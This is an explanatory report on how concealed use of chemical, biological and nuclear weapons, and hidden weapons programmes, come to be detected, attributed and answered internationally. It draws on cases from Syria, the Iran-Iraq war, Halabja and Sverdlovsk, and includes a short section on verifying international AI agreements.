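# How quickly concealed misuse of weapons and AI is recognised and answered internationally

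## The stages between a concealed violation and the international response

International agreements ban chemical and biological weapons outright and forbid most countries from acquiring nuclear ones. States and armed groups that break these bans usually hide or deny it. Other governments must then learn of the violation, establish what happened, work out who did it and decide how to respond. This can take days or many years, and a violator can use that time to repeat an attack, clear away evidence or finish a weapon. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem, since people can misuse it and governments can develop it in secret.

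Violations come in two forms. Concealed misuse is a prohibited or harmful use of a capability that the user hides or denies. A covert programme is hidden development, production or possession of a capability, whether or not anyone uses it.

### Five dates

The delay between a concealed violation and the international response is easiest to study as five dated events. The first is the act itself. The second is the first outside report, when a survivor, doctor, journalist or foreign official tells people outside the violator's control. The third is the technical finding, the result of verification, which means using agreed procedures to establish whether someone kept or broke a rule. The fourth is attribution, which identifies who carried out or ordered the act. The fifth is the response, which is any measure that others take because of the violation, from condemnation to sanctions, force or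 prosecution.

An invented case shows how the dates add up.

| Event | Date | Days since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act: soldiers release a nerve agent in a village | 1 March | – |
| First outside report: a doctor's video reaches foreign journalists | 11 March | 10 |
| Technical finding: inspectors confirm the agent | 9 June | 90 |
| Attribution: investigators name the army unit | 6 December | 180 |
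| Response: other states impose sanctions | 15 January | 40 |

The total delay is 10 + 90 + 180 + 40 = 320 days, most of which came from the 180-day search for a culprit. If the inspectors had needed 30 days instead of 90, the total would still have been 260 days.

The intervals still add up when events happen out of order. If the other states impose their sanctions on 20 March, relying on their own intelligence, the last interval is minus 261 days and the total falls to 19 days. The finding and the attribution come in June and December as before, but they now support or cast doubt on a decision that governments have already made.

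A sarin attack hit the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Three days later, President Donald Trump announced a cruise missile strike on the air base that he said Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad had used to stage the attack, as Davenport reported in *Sarin Attack Prompts U.S. Strikes* (2017). According to a news chronology, *Chain of events after suspected Syria chemical attack*, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution demanding Syrian cooperation with an investigation on 13 April. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announced test results showing sarin or a similar substance on 19 April, and France's foreign minister blamed the Syrian government on 26 April.

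The formal steps took much longer. The OPCW sent its fact-finding report to the UN on 29 June, and the Security Council received it the next day with the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017). A joint OPCW-UN investigation named the Syrian government on 26 October, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Syria*, a chart of chemical attacks in the country.

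The finding came on day 15 if the first laboratory results count, or on day 86 if only the full report does. Attribution came on day 3 if Trump's statement counts, on day 22 from France, and on day 205 from the body with an international mandate to decide. Any figure for how long it took should be given with the sources of the finding and attribution used.

Stages can also be skipped. After a large sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus on 21 August 2013, UN inspectors reported within 26 days, but their mandate did not allow them to assign blame. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022* shows that the United States and Russia agreed on the main response, a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, two days before the report appeared.

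Recognition is the point at which governments or international bodies publicly acknowledge that misuse has probably occurred. It has no fixed place in the order of stages. The first reported allegation of chemical weapons use in Syria concerned the city of Homs on 23 December 2012. On 25 April 2013, day 123, US intelligence agencies told two senators that the Syrian government "may have" used sarin on a small scale. On 13 June, day 172, the White House expressed "high confidence" that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. Only the June statement clearly counts as recognition by the United States, because "may have" is weaker than "probably".

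Separating the finding of a violation from the response is common practice in the field. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the difficulty of determining non-compliance separately from the tools for dealing with it. The separation matters most when time is running out. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. He subtracts the delay in carrying out a response from the time the follower would need to catch up with the halted leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so in his example the catch-up time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a six-month response could be fast enough in the first year and too late in the third.

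### Use and programmes

Investigators can often date a chemical attack to the day, because people fall ill in a known place. Laboratories can test blood samples and contaminated soil. A covert programme may have no victims and no known location. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to sites that international inspectors were visiting, and the inspectors missed it. The programme was discovered only because Iraq was defeated in the 1991 Gulf War, as Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

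The five dates therefore mean somewhat different things for a programme than for an attack. The "act" lasts for years, and the first outside report may be a tip from a spy or a defector. Inspectors need to know which site to ask for, and then get access to it, before they can find anything. Attribution is usually easy, since a large secret facility normally belongs to the state on whose land it stands. After an attack, several armed groups may be fighting nearby, and each can blame another.

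Here too, a response can come before a finding. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria several years before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

A single country can present both problems. Syria's chemical attacks can be dated, but the undeclared parts of its chemical weapons programme cannot. When Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in October 2013, it declared 1,328 metric tons of chemical agent and 12 production facilities. The U.S. Department of Defense maintained that the government had left out parts of the programme.

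### The treaties and their inspectors

The Geneva Protocol, the oldest of the bans, prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. It took effect on 8 February 1928 and had 146 member states in April 2025, according to The Trench's centenary study, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, notes that the Protocol has no verification mechanism and implicitly leaves out civil wars. France nevertheless judged in September 2013 that Syria's use of sarin in its civil war had violated the Protocol.

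The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 extended the ban on germ weapons and toxins to development, production and stockpiling, but it has no inspectors. If a country is suspected of using such weapons, the only international way to investigate is the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, which draws experts from a roster when a member state reports an alleged attack. The treaty's members are still negotiating over verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that a working group with a four-year mandate had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, with several questions open and a review conference due in 2027.

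The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), began work the same year and investigates alleged use in member states. For countries outside the treaty, the UN mechanism applies and the OPCW assists, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

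Under nuclear safeguards, IAEA inspectors verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. These states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and monitor the sites. Negotiators designed this system for declared sites, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones while under it. Since the late 1990s, many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. But Baker finds that the IAEA still has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared facilities and depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

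These differences affect the dates, because a technical finding by a standing inspectorate has an author, a procedure and a publication date. The BWC has no such inspectorate, so a suspicion about a hidden laboratory may never lead to a finding.

### Why the delays are hard to measure

The first difficulty in timing a programme is choosing its start date. Theaim could be to count from the political decision, the first purchase abroad, the first building or the first gram of material, and the choice can change the result by years. Often none of these dates is public. IAEA inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. Baker, writing in 2023, could not say how much time had passed between the activity and its discovery.

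Official evaluations can also remain unresolved. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol and the underlying safeguards agreement in force. An unfinished evaluation does not imply that a state has violated its obligations.

Average delays calculated from known cases are too short, because the violations concealed longest are the last to enter the record. If five programmes begin in the same year and are discovered after 2, 5, 9, 20 and 30 years, someone who studies the record in year ten will know of only three. They will calculate an average delay of a little over five years, when the true average is 13.2.

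Baker gives reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. A country that wants its arsenal to deter enemies or bring prestige has to let others know about it, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. These reasons are fairly persuasive for finished nuclear arsenals, although Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. They are much less persuasive for a programme abandoned early, or for a biological weapon whose attraction is that an outbreak might pass for natural.

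Intelligence services complicate the record further because they may know of a violation long before anyone speaks publicly. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, reports that the government kept quiet even though officials recognised that publicity would help other countries prevent and punish the effort. Its main explanation is that the government wanted to protect its sources and methods. A target who learns of an intercept can change telephones, and an exposed informant may go to prison or die. Washington released photographs of Soviet missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the head of the CIA afterwards circulated an assessment of how the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection. A government may also fear that news of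 one country's bomb will push that country's neighbours to build their own.

Public statements can lag behind private ones or conflict with them. On 15 January 2013, a secret cable from the US consul general in Istanbul described compelling evidence that the Syrian army had used a chemical weapon in Homs. The next day, a White House spokesman said the alleged incident did not match the information the White House had. The two officials may have disagreed, but a timeline of American knowledge based only on public statements would omit the cable.

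Intelligence agencies do not always know first. An analysis on the political science site Good Authority found that since the 1960s they had underestimated other countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. The 2003 overestimate of Iraq's progress was an exception. A long public silence can mean that governments knew and chose not to speak, or that they did not know, and often only declassified papers can show which.

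### Three AI cases

AI has no treaty comparable to the CWC and no inspection body like the OPCW. International agreements on the most advanced systems exist only as proposals, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. The five dates still apply, but they fit some AI cases better than others.

Misuse of a commercial model resembles concealed use. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it, can examine its customers' requests and may be the first to notice a crime. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge, so there are no provider logs, and the first outside report may have to come from a victim.

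An attack using AI in weapons also leaves victims and a site. The technical finding is the difficult stage, because wreckage may not show whether software or a person selected the target. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell one missile type from another by its neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, for which no comparable method exists. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

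Undeclared AI development is the counterpart of a covert weapons programme, but no international agreement yet obliges a state to declare its AI development, so secrecy breaks no such rule. Proposed agreements would create that duty, and only then could a state violate it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification much as nuclear inspectors do, into checking declared uses of computing power and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. Its methods cover projects that run thousands of specialised chips for months, but not a criminal with a single account on a commercial model.

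## How Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran came to be acknowledged

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980 and expected to win within days. The war lasted almost eight years, and Iraqi forces used poison gas for much of that time. Iran had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931.

According to Iranian accounts, Iraq's gas attacks began in January 1981. Other governments took more than three years to acknowledge them, and the UN Security Council took more than five to name Iraq. The Iranian accounts give only the month, so the intervals below are in months.

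| Date | Step | Months since January 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1981 | First chemical attack, by Iranian accounts | 0 |
| Mid-1982 | First independent reports | about 18 |
| Second half of 1983 | Iraqi attacks escalate | 30–35 |
| 3 November 1983 | Iran complains to the UN | 34 |
| 5 March 1984 | The United States publicly accuses Iraq | 38 |
| 26 March 1984 | The UN publishes its specialists' findings | 38 |
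| 30 March 1984 | The Security Council condemns the attacks but names no one | 38 |
| 21 March 1986 | The Council names Iraqi forces in a statement | 62 |
| 16 March 1988 | Iraq attacks the Kurdish town of Halabja | 86 |
| 9 May 1988 | The Council passes Resolution 612 | 88 |
| 26 August 1988 | The Council passes Resolution 620 | 91 |

### Thin reports, 1980–83

The starting date is the least reliable entry in the table. It comes from The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, a 2001 research note that puts the first independent reports a year and a half later. But *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq-Iran War*, a 1984 fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the allegations back to November 1980, when Tehran Radio accused Iraq of chemical bombing at Susangerd. Counting from that broadcast would add two months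 to every interval.

Iraq probably had no lethal chemical agents at the time of the earliest Iranian reports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that Iraq's intelligence service had failed to develop chemical agents by 1978, and that the defence ministry founded the main production programme only in June 1981. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Programs*, Iraqi forces used riot control agents in 1982, mustard gas from mid-1983 and the nerve agent tabun from March 1984. Those first Iranian reports may therefore describe tear gas, small experiments or mistakes. In August 1982 US officials told the press they were "confident" that Iraq had only tear gas, and they may well have been right at the time. A later State Department cable dated Iraq's use of lethal agents to October 1982.

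The length of the delay depends heavily on the start date. If the count starts with Iraq's use of mustard gas in mid-1983, public acknowledgement took about eight months rather than 38.

Iran's claims also gave outsiders reason for doubt. Iranian officials alleged that Iraq had used arsenic compounds and "microbic" weapons as well as mustard gas. They accused Britain, France, Brazil and the Soviet Union of supplying Iraq, and disclosed no basis for any of these claims. SIPRI warned in 1984 that the war and concurrent negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had both encouraged disinformation.

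Iran did not formally complain to the UN about Iraq's use of chemical weapons until 3 November 1983, when about 34 of the 38 months had passed. It had little reason to expect a sympathetic response. Its new government had held American diplomats hostage and was trying to destabilise the Arab monarchies, while the United States, Western Europe, the Gulf states and the Soviet Union were helping Iraq. The Protocol also had no inspectorate, and the UN did not set up a standing procedure for such complaints until 1987.

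### The mission of March 1984

Iran's letter asked for a mission to inspect damage to civilian areas. Iraq replied that the Security Council had just passed a resolution on the entire conflict and that the parties should carry it out as a whole. Iran had rejected that resolution. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, proposed a mission with a combined mandate, and letters went back and forth for months.

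During those months Iran was sending wounded soldiers to hospitals in Europe and Japan, where foreign doctors could see the burns. On 7 March 1984 the International Committee of the Red Cross announced that its staff had visited 160 wounded men in Tehran whose injuries suggested the use of prohibited substances. UN Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar then sent four specialists on his own authority, citing the moral responsibilities of his office. They reached Tehran on 13 March, 131 days after Iran's complaint.

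The UN Secretary-General had asked the specialists to determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Iran and, if so, of what type and to what extent. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) records that they visited two sites in the war zone on 14 March. At the first, a marsh, they examined seven empty bomb casings. At the second, an area of open desert that Iraqi aircraft had allegedly bombed the day before, they found two damaged bombs and one that had not exploded. Iranian volunteers removed the fuse and, under the specialists' supervision, drew off 40 to 50 millilitres of dark brown, oily liquid. The specialists packed the samples themselves. A Swedish laboratory found that the liquid was more than 98 per cent mustard gas, and a Swiss one put the figure at just under 90 per cent.

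The patients' injuries were consistent with this result. They had blisters, darkened skin and damaged airways, and most had too few white blood cells. One man's count had fallen to 300 per cubic millimetre, compared with a normal level of about 6,000, and he died the night after the examination.

The evidence for tabun was weaker and came from an alleged attack on 17 March, while the team was in Tehran. The next day, at an infirmary in the city of Ahvaz, Iranian officials showed the team a liquid that a soldier had reportedly collected from a leaking bomb. The team asked for pieces of the bomb, but the officials said there was no time to fetch them. The team could not confirm where the liquid had come from. However, both laboratories identified tabun, and the six patients the team had time to examine had symptoms that pointed to a nerve agent. SIPRI noted that this might be the first use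 of nerve gas in combat, but still added the qualification "if the reports are true".

The specialists submitted their report on 21 March, eight days after arriving. They concluded unanimously that chemical weapons had been dropped as aerial bombs in the areas they inspected, and that the agents were mustard gas and tabun. They lacked the time and resources to determine how extensively the weapons had been used.

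The team did not name Iraq, because Pérez de Cuéllar had not asked who was responsible. He probably left that question out because he was also mediating between the two governments. The bombs alone would not have shown who dropped them, since they carried no Iraqi markings, the instructions on the fuses were in Spanish, and SIPRI suspected an international trade in such casings. But members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards told the team that three Iraqi aircraft had dropped bombs at the first site, and Iraq was the only country at war with Iran, so it was easy to infer that Iraq was responsible.

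Iraq denied the attacks, and its officials suggested that the patients the Red Cross had visited had been injured away from the front. On 17 March an Iraqi corps commander told foreign reporters that his forces had not used chemical weapons so far, but that he would not hesitate to use them if he had permission and needed to finish off the enemy.

### What Washington knew

Declassified records show that the US government knew about Iraq's chemical attacks well before the UN did. *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003) includes 61 of these records, most obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 November 1983, two days before Iran's complaint, the State Department official Jonathan Howe told Secretary of State George Shultz of further information confirming Iraq's "almost daily" use of chemical weapons. The US government first said publicly that Iraq had used them on 5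 March 1984, 125 days later.

Majalla's *Turning a Blind Eye* recounts that Howe wanted to act, and wrote that the best chance of stopping the gas attacks might be to raise them when telling Iraq about any help the National Security Council decided to give it in the war. President Ronald Reagan's directive on the war, dated 26 November, did not mention chemical weapons. On 20 December his envoy Donald Rumsfeld met the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, and according to detailed notes of the meeting did not mention them either. Rumsfeld did raise them with the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, as one of several things that made it difficult for the United States to do more for Iraq.

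The State Department said it limited itself to "close monitoring" because the United States was neutral, its sources were sensitive, and action was unlikely to achieve anything. The claim of neutrality is doubtful, since Washington was secretly giving Iraq intelligence. American officials feared that an Iranian victory would threaten the Gulf's oil. According to HuffPost, Richard Murphy, then an assistant secretary of state, later said that this fear "skewed our view of what was humane and what was inhumane".

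American diplomats did press Iraq in private. The Iran Times, drawing on the same declassified records, counts warnings to Baghdad in November 1983, December 1983 and February 1984, and argues that officials kept quiet in public because they thought private diplomacy was more likely to succeed. The State Department believed that Iraq had stopped its chemical attacks after the November warning and resumed them in February. The warning may have caused the pause, but a lull in the fighting before Iran launched a major offensive on 16 February would explain it equally well.

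The statement of 5 March condemned Iraq by name, and the United States appears to have been the first outside government to do so publicly. US officials had already stopped a shipment to Iraq of 22,000 pounds of a chemical used to make nerve agents, and on 30 March Washington restricted exports of five such chemicals to Iraq and Iran. But on 14 March the State Department had instructed its diplomats to seek a motion of "no decision" on an Iranian draft resolution at the UN Human Rights Commission that condemned Iraq, and to abstain if that failed. Shultz also wanted Aziz to hear that the American wish for better relations was "undiminished", according to a cable quoted in the press report *Rumsfeld in Iraq* (2003).

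### From condemning the attacks to naming Iraq

The Security Council took up the specialists' report in late March, while Britain and the Netherlands were drafting a resolution. On 29 March the Iraqi diplomat Nizar Hamdoon told the State Department that his government preferred a statement by the Council's president, which carries less legal weight than a resolution. Iraq also wanted the text to mention earlier resolutions and progress towards ending the war, and not to name any country as having used chemical weapons.

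The next day the UN Security Council issued a presidential statement. In the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1984), Council members "strongly condemn" the use of chemical weapons without saying who had used them. They also recall earlier resolutions, call for a peaceful settlement and urge "both parties" to respect humanitarian law. A State Department official wrote in a memo that the text contained everything Hamdoon had wanted. The record of the Council's *2524th Meeting* (1984) shows that it opened at 12.45 p.m. and closed ten minutes later, without a debate.

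The same thing happened on a smaller scale after new attacks in March 1985. A State Department spokesman declined on a Monday to say whether Iraq had used chemical weapons, then confirmed the next day that it had (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Manuel Dominguez, one of the 1984 specialists, examined Iranian patients in European hospitals. According to *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war*, his report of 8 April confirmed that mustard gas had injured Iranian soldiers. Later that month the UN Security Council declared itself "appalled" at the use of chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers, but still did not identify who had used them.

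The UN named Iraq as responsible for the chemical attacks in March 1986. A second UN mission visited Iran from 26 February to 3 March and interviewed Iraqi prisoners, who said their own side's mustard gas had hit them. The specialists concluded unanimously that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons "on many occasions", and the UN issued their report on 12 March. Nine days later, the members of the UN Security Council repeated that conclusion in *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986) and condemned the attacks as a clear violation of the Geneva Protocol. The war continued for another 29 months, although The Trench places the naming of Iraq in its "final stages".

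In February 1986, the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in Resolution 582 without saying who had used them. Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, finds that none of the Council's resolutions from 1986 to 1988 named Iraq as responsible.

Iraq meanwhile began accusing Iran of using chemical weapons too. When Aziz admitted Iraqi chemical warfare in 1988, he said Iran had used chemical weapons first. The Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* tests this claim against Iraq's own military intelligence files. The files list four Iranian uses of gas up to April 1987, all tear gas, the earliest in 1983. In 1986 a UN team offered to investigate Iraq's allegations, but Iraqi officials declined.

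The accusations still affected how the UN Security Council described the use of chemical weapons. In 1987 UN specialists went to Iraq for the first time and found Iraqi soldiers with mustard gas injuries. They found no trace of mustard gas on the shells that Iraqi officials presented as Iranian, and reported that they could not determine how the soldiers had been injured. Wind and mistakes had exposed Iraqi troops to their own side's gas before. But the Security Council now mentioned injured Iraqi soldiers in the same sentence as Iraq's attacks on Iranians.

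### Halabja

By the night of 15 March 1988, Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had nearly captured Halabja, a Kurdish town in northern Iraq. Iraqi forces shelled and bombed it the next morning and began chemical attacks that afternoon. A Kurdish researcher later concluded that at least 3,200 residents had died. Iran counted more than 5,500 dead, and *America Didn't Seem to Mind Poison Gas* (Hiltermann, 2003) cites a figure of about 6,800 from local relief organisations.

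Within days, Iran took foreign journalists to see the bodies. On 23 March the US State Department spokesman, Charles Redman, said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons, but that there were "indications that Iran may also have used chemical artillery shells". A fuller version of this claim later circulated, in which Iraqi planes dropped mustard gas and Iranian gunners then fired hydrogen cyanide at fleeing civilians whom they mistook for Iraqi troops.

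The Trench traces this account to its likely source, an update that the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated on the day Redman spoke. In it, the agency stated that cyanogen chloride, a cyanide compound, had reportedly caused most of the deaths. Its analysts reasoned that Iraq had never used that agent and that Iran had shown interest in it. American officials also referred to intercepted battlefield messages, which they have not released. Unless those messages contain stronger evidence, the case against Iran rests on two guesses, that cyanogen chloride caused most of the deaths and that it belonged to Iran.

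Some evidence supported the guess that the poison used at Halabja was cyanide. A team from the medical charity Médecins sans Frontières saw blue cheeks and fingernails and concluded that cyanide was very probably involved, and a Belgian laboratory reported cyanide in samples from survivors. But cyanide would be expected to redden its victims, whereas a high dose of a nerve agent such as sarin can turn them blue. The Belgian toxicologist went to Halabja in April and found no cyanide in six further samples, three of which showed signs of a nerve agent. Tabun, which Iraq had used since 1984, can also release hydrogen cyanide as it breaks down, so even a true finding of cyanide would not have implicated Iran.

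The rest of the story also fits the evidence poorly. Survivors said planes dropped the chemicals while families were still at home, and the charity's team found that people had died while driving, eating or fetching water. Hydrogen cyanide disperses so fast that killing thousands of fleeing people would have required batteries of rocket launchers, not ordinary artillery. Iraqi files that Kurds seized in 1991 include a telex of 11 April 1988 in which military intelligence officers referred to "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja".

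Iran later declared that it had produced mustard gas in 1987 and 1988, and Libyan rebels found Iranian-made mustard shells and bombs in 2011 and 2012. Captured Iraqi records also contain several allegations that Iran used chemical weapons in battle. None of this shows that Iran used them at Halabja, and there is strong evidence that Iraq alone carried out the attack there.

The UN Security Council responded 54 days after the attack with *Security Council resolution 612 (1988)*. It expressed dismay at the use of chemical weapons "on an even more intensive scale than before" and condemned it, again without naming Iraq. It also called on other states to control exports to both countries of chemicals used to make such weapons. *An Inconvenient Truth*, The Nation's review of Hiltermann's book on Halabja, attributes this even-handed text to the American claim about Iran. According to DW, Hiltermann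 also holds that Washington delayed action at the Council.

Blaming Iran for the Halabja attack probably helped Iraq, since it gave governments that wanted to avoid the subject a reason to speak of both sides. But it cannot fully explain the reluctance to blame Iraq, because two years earlier the Security Council had adopted Resolution 582 without naming Iraq as the user of chemical weapons.

### Ignorance and unwillingness

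Ignorance explains much of the delay in roughly the first 34 of the 91 months from January 1981 to Resolution 620, before Iran complained. Reports were few, the agents were uncertain, and Iraq may not have had mustard gas in quantity before 1983. There was already some unwillingness to acknowledge the attacks, since a State Department cable dated lethal use to October 1982 and described reported attacks in July and August 1983. But the cable was written in November 1983 and does not prove that officials knew of the attacks when they happened.

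For the next four months, the United States knew about Iraq's chemical attacks but did not say so publicly. Iran still lacked the proof it needed to make its case at the UN, according to Dawn's account of declassified CIA files, and American evidence could have provided it.

The remaining 53 months are the hardest to excuse. After 26 March 1984 any government could read the UN's laboratory results, and after March 1986 it could also read that Iraq had used the weapons. More knowledge would not have changed the wording of the 1988 resolutions, because Council members had already named Iraqi forces in their 1986 and 1987 statements and left the name out of the resolutions after the worst attack of the war.

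In *An Agonizing Death*, Walker (2017) finds from declassified records that the US government wanted both to prevent an Iranian victory and to curb Iraq's use of chemical weapons. He rejects the popular charge that it actively approved of the attacks. This fits Washington's private warnings and export controls, but it also means that Washington put preventing an Iranian victory first whenever the two aims conflicted. The Wilson Center argues that the United States knew far more than it disclosed but had little or no power to change Saddam's behaviour. SIPRI observed that reports of Iraqi gas attacks dwindled after the UN Security Council's statement of March 1984, but this is weak evidence of influence because Iranian media had also stopped publicising the attacks.

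According to Middle East Quarterly's *A Poisonous Affair* (2008), Hiltermann argues that Iraq took the lack of clear condemnation as tacit approval to escalate. The attacks did grow, but so did production, which rose from tens of tons of mustard gas by 1983 to several thousand tons of various agents by 1989. Iraq would therefore have had more to use whatever the Council said.

The effect on Iran is better documented. In March 1984 a UN official warned American diplomats that Iran might make chemical weapons itself if other countries did not condemn Iraq, and Iran later did. After the attack on Halabja, Iran's leaders feared that a large city such as Tabriz could be next. When Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire in the summer of 1988, he cited Iraq's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's inability to neutralise them. The fighting ended on 20 August. Six days later, the UN Security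 Council recorded in *Security Council resolution 620 (1988)* that the use of chemical weapons against Iranians had become "more intense and frequent".

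## How hidden weapons programmes are discovered

To discover a weapons programme that has not yet hurt anyone, outsiders have to find a person who will talk, a building, an invoice or a trace of material, and then work out what it means. They have no patients to examine, unlike the European doctors who recognised mustard burns on gassed soldiers flown in by Iran. Finding and interpreting the evidence took more than fourteen years for the Soviet germ weapons programme, and more than twelve for the chemical munitions that Syria withheld in 2013.

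### Routes to discovery

Informants are the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons, according to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, because the store itself is hard to detect. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, even without shielding. Making the weapons takes at least several hundred people, any of whom may talk. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group disclosed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, where Iran was building a plant to enrich uranium. Evidence of a secret enrichment programme had been emerging in public since 1995, but the disclosure gave inspectors a specific site they could ask to visit.

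A leak helps to expose a hidden weapons programme only if it reaches someone who understands it. Security officers on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the official history cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. In 1943 they traced several sermons about the energy in uranium-235 to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Most of the leaks were careless talk that did not lead to the project's discovery. The Soviet Union learned about the bomb from informants inside the project.

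Governments also monitor other countries remotely, using satellites and signals interception, which arms control treaties call national technical means. How much they can detect depends on how a country makes its bomb material. A reactor producing enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. A centrifuge plant enriching enough uranium for ten bombs needs roughly 10,000 square metres of floor space and 300 kilowatts of electricity, which is typical of a large commercial building and far less than a data centre for training advanced AI needs. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. South Africa nevertheless built six weapons in the 1980s and did not admit this until March 1993.

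Purchases leave records in other countries. In October 2003 American and British officials had a German-owned freighter diverted to an Italian port, where they found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The parts came from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Libya was already talking to both governments about its weapons, and on 19 December it announced that it would give them up.

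Inspectors who can get inside a plant can wipe its surfaces and analyse the particles. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples contained plutonium of several ages, so it had separated plutonium more than once. Sampling works much less well when nobody knows where the plant is. A 1999 study by an IAEA group concluded that a network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East would probably detect krypton gas from a hidden plutonium plant more than 100 kilometres away. The stations would miss centrifuge plants almost everywhere, because a small one releases at most a gram of enriched uranium a year.

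Some hidden weapons programmes are discovered when an accident exposes a laboratory, or when a government loses a war or falls from power and can no longer keep inspectors out.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the work it prohibited. Much of that work went to Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973–74 that passed for a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The army kept its own laboratories, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people in the Urals.

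On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and drifted over the southern part of the city. People there fell ill within days, and at least 66 died. Officials blamed meat from infected animals. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies.

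| Date | Step | Months since April 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 April 1979 | Anthrax spores escape | 0 |
| October 1979 | A Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt reports a germ accident | 6 |
| 18 March 1980 | The United States publicly raises its suspicions | 11 |
| October 1989 | A Biopreparat director defects to Britain | 126 |
| May 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits a military cause | 157 |
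| November 1994 | Scientists publish a reconstruction of the outbreak | 187 |

American suspicion arose within a year, but whether it was right was disputed for another twelve. The Soviet government answered within days that the cause was bad meat. This was a reasonable explanation, since anthrax infects livestock in the Urals and people catch it from carcasses. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA consulted in 1980, came to think the Soviet account plausible, and he still thought so in 1988, when Soviet doctors toured the United States with slides and case histories to support it. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could question the victims' families or examine the autopsy material.

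Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad for the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, defected during a trip to France in October 1989. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was far bigger than Western analysts had supposed and was working on plague, among other diseases. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in private in 1990 but said little in public. In January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied any offensive work.

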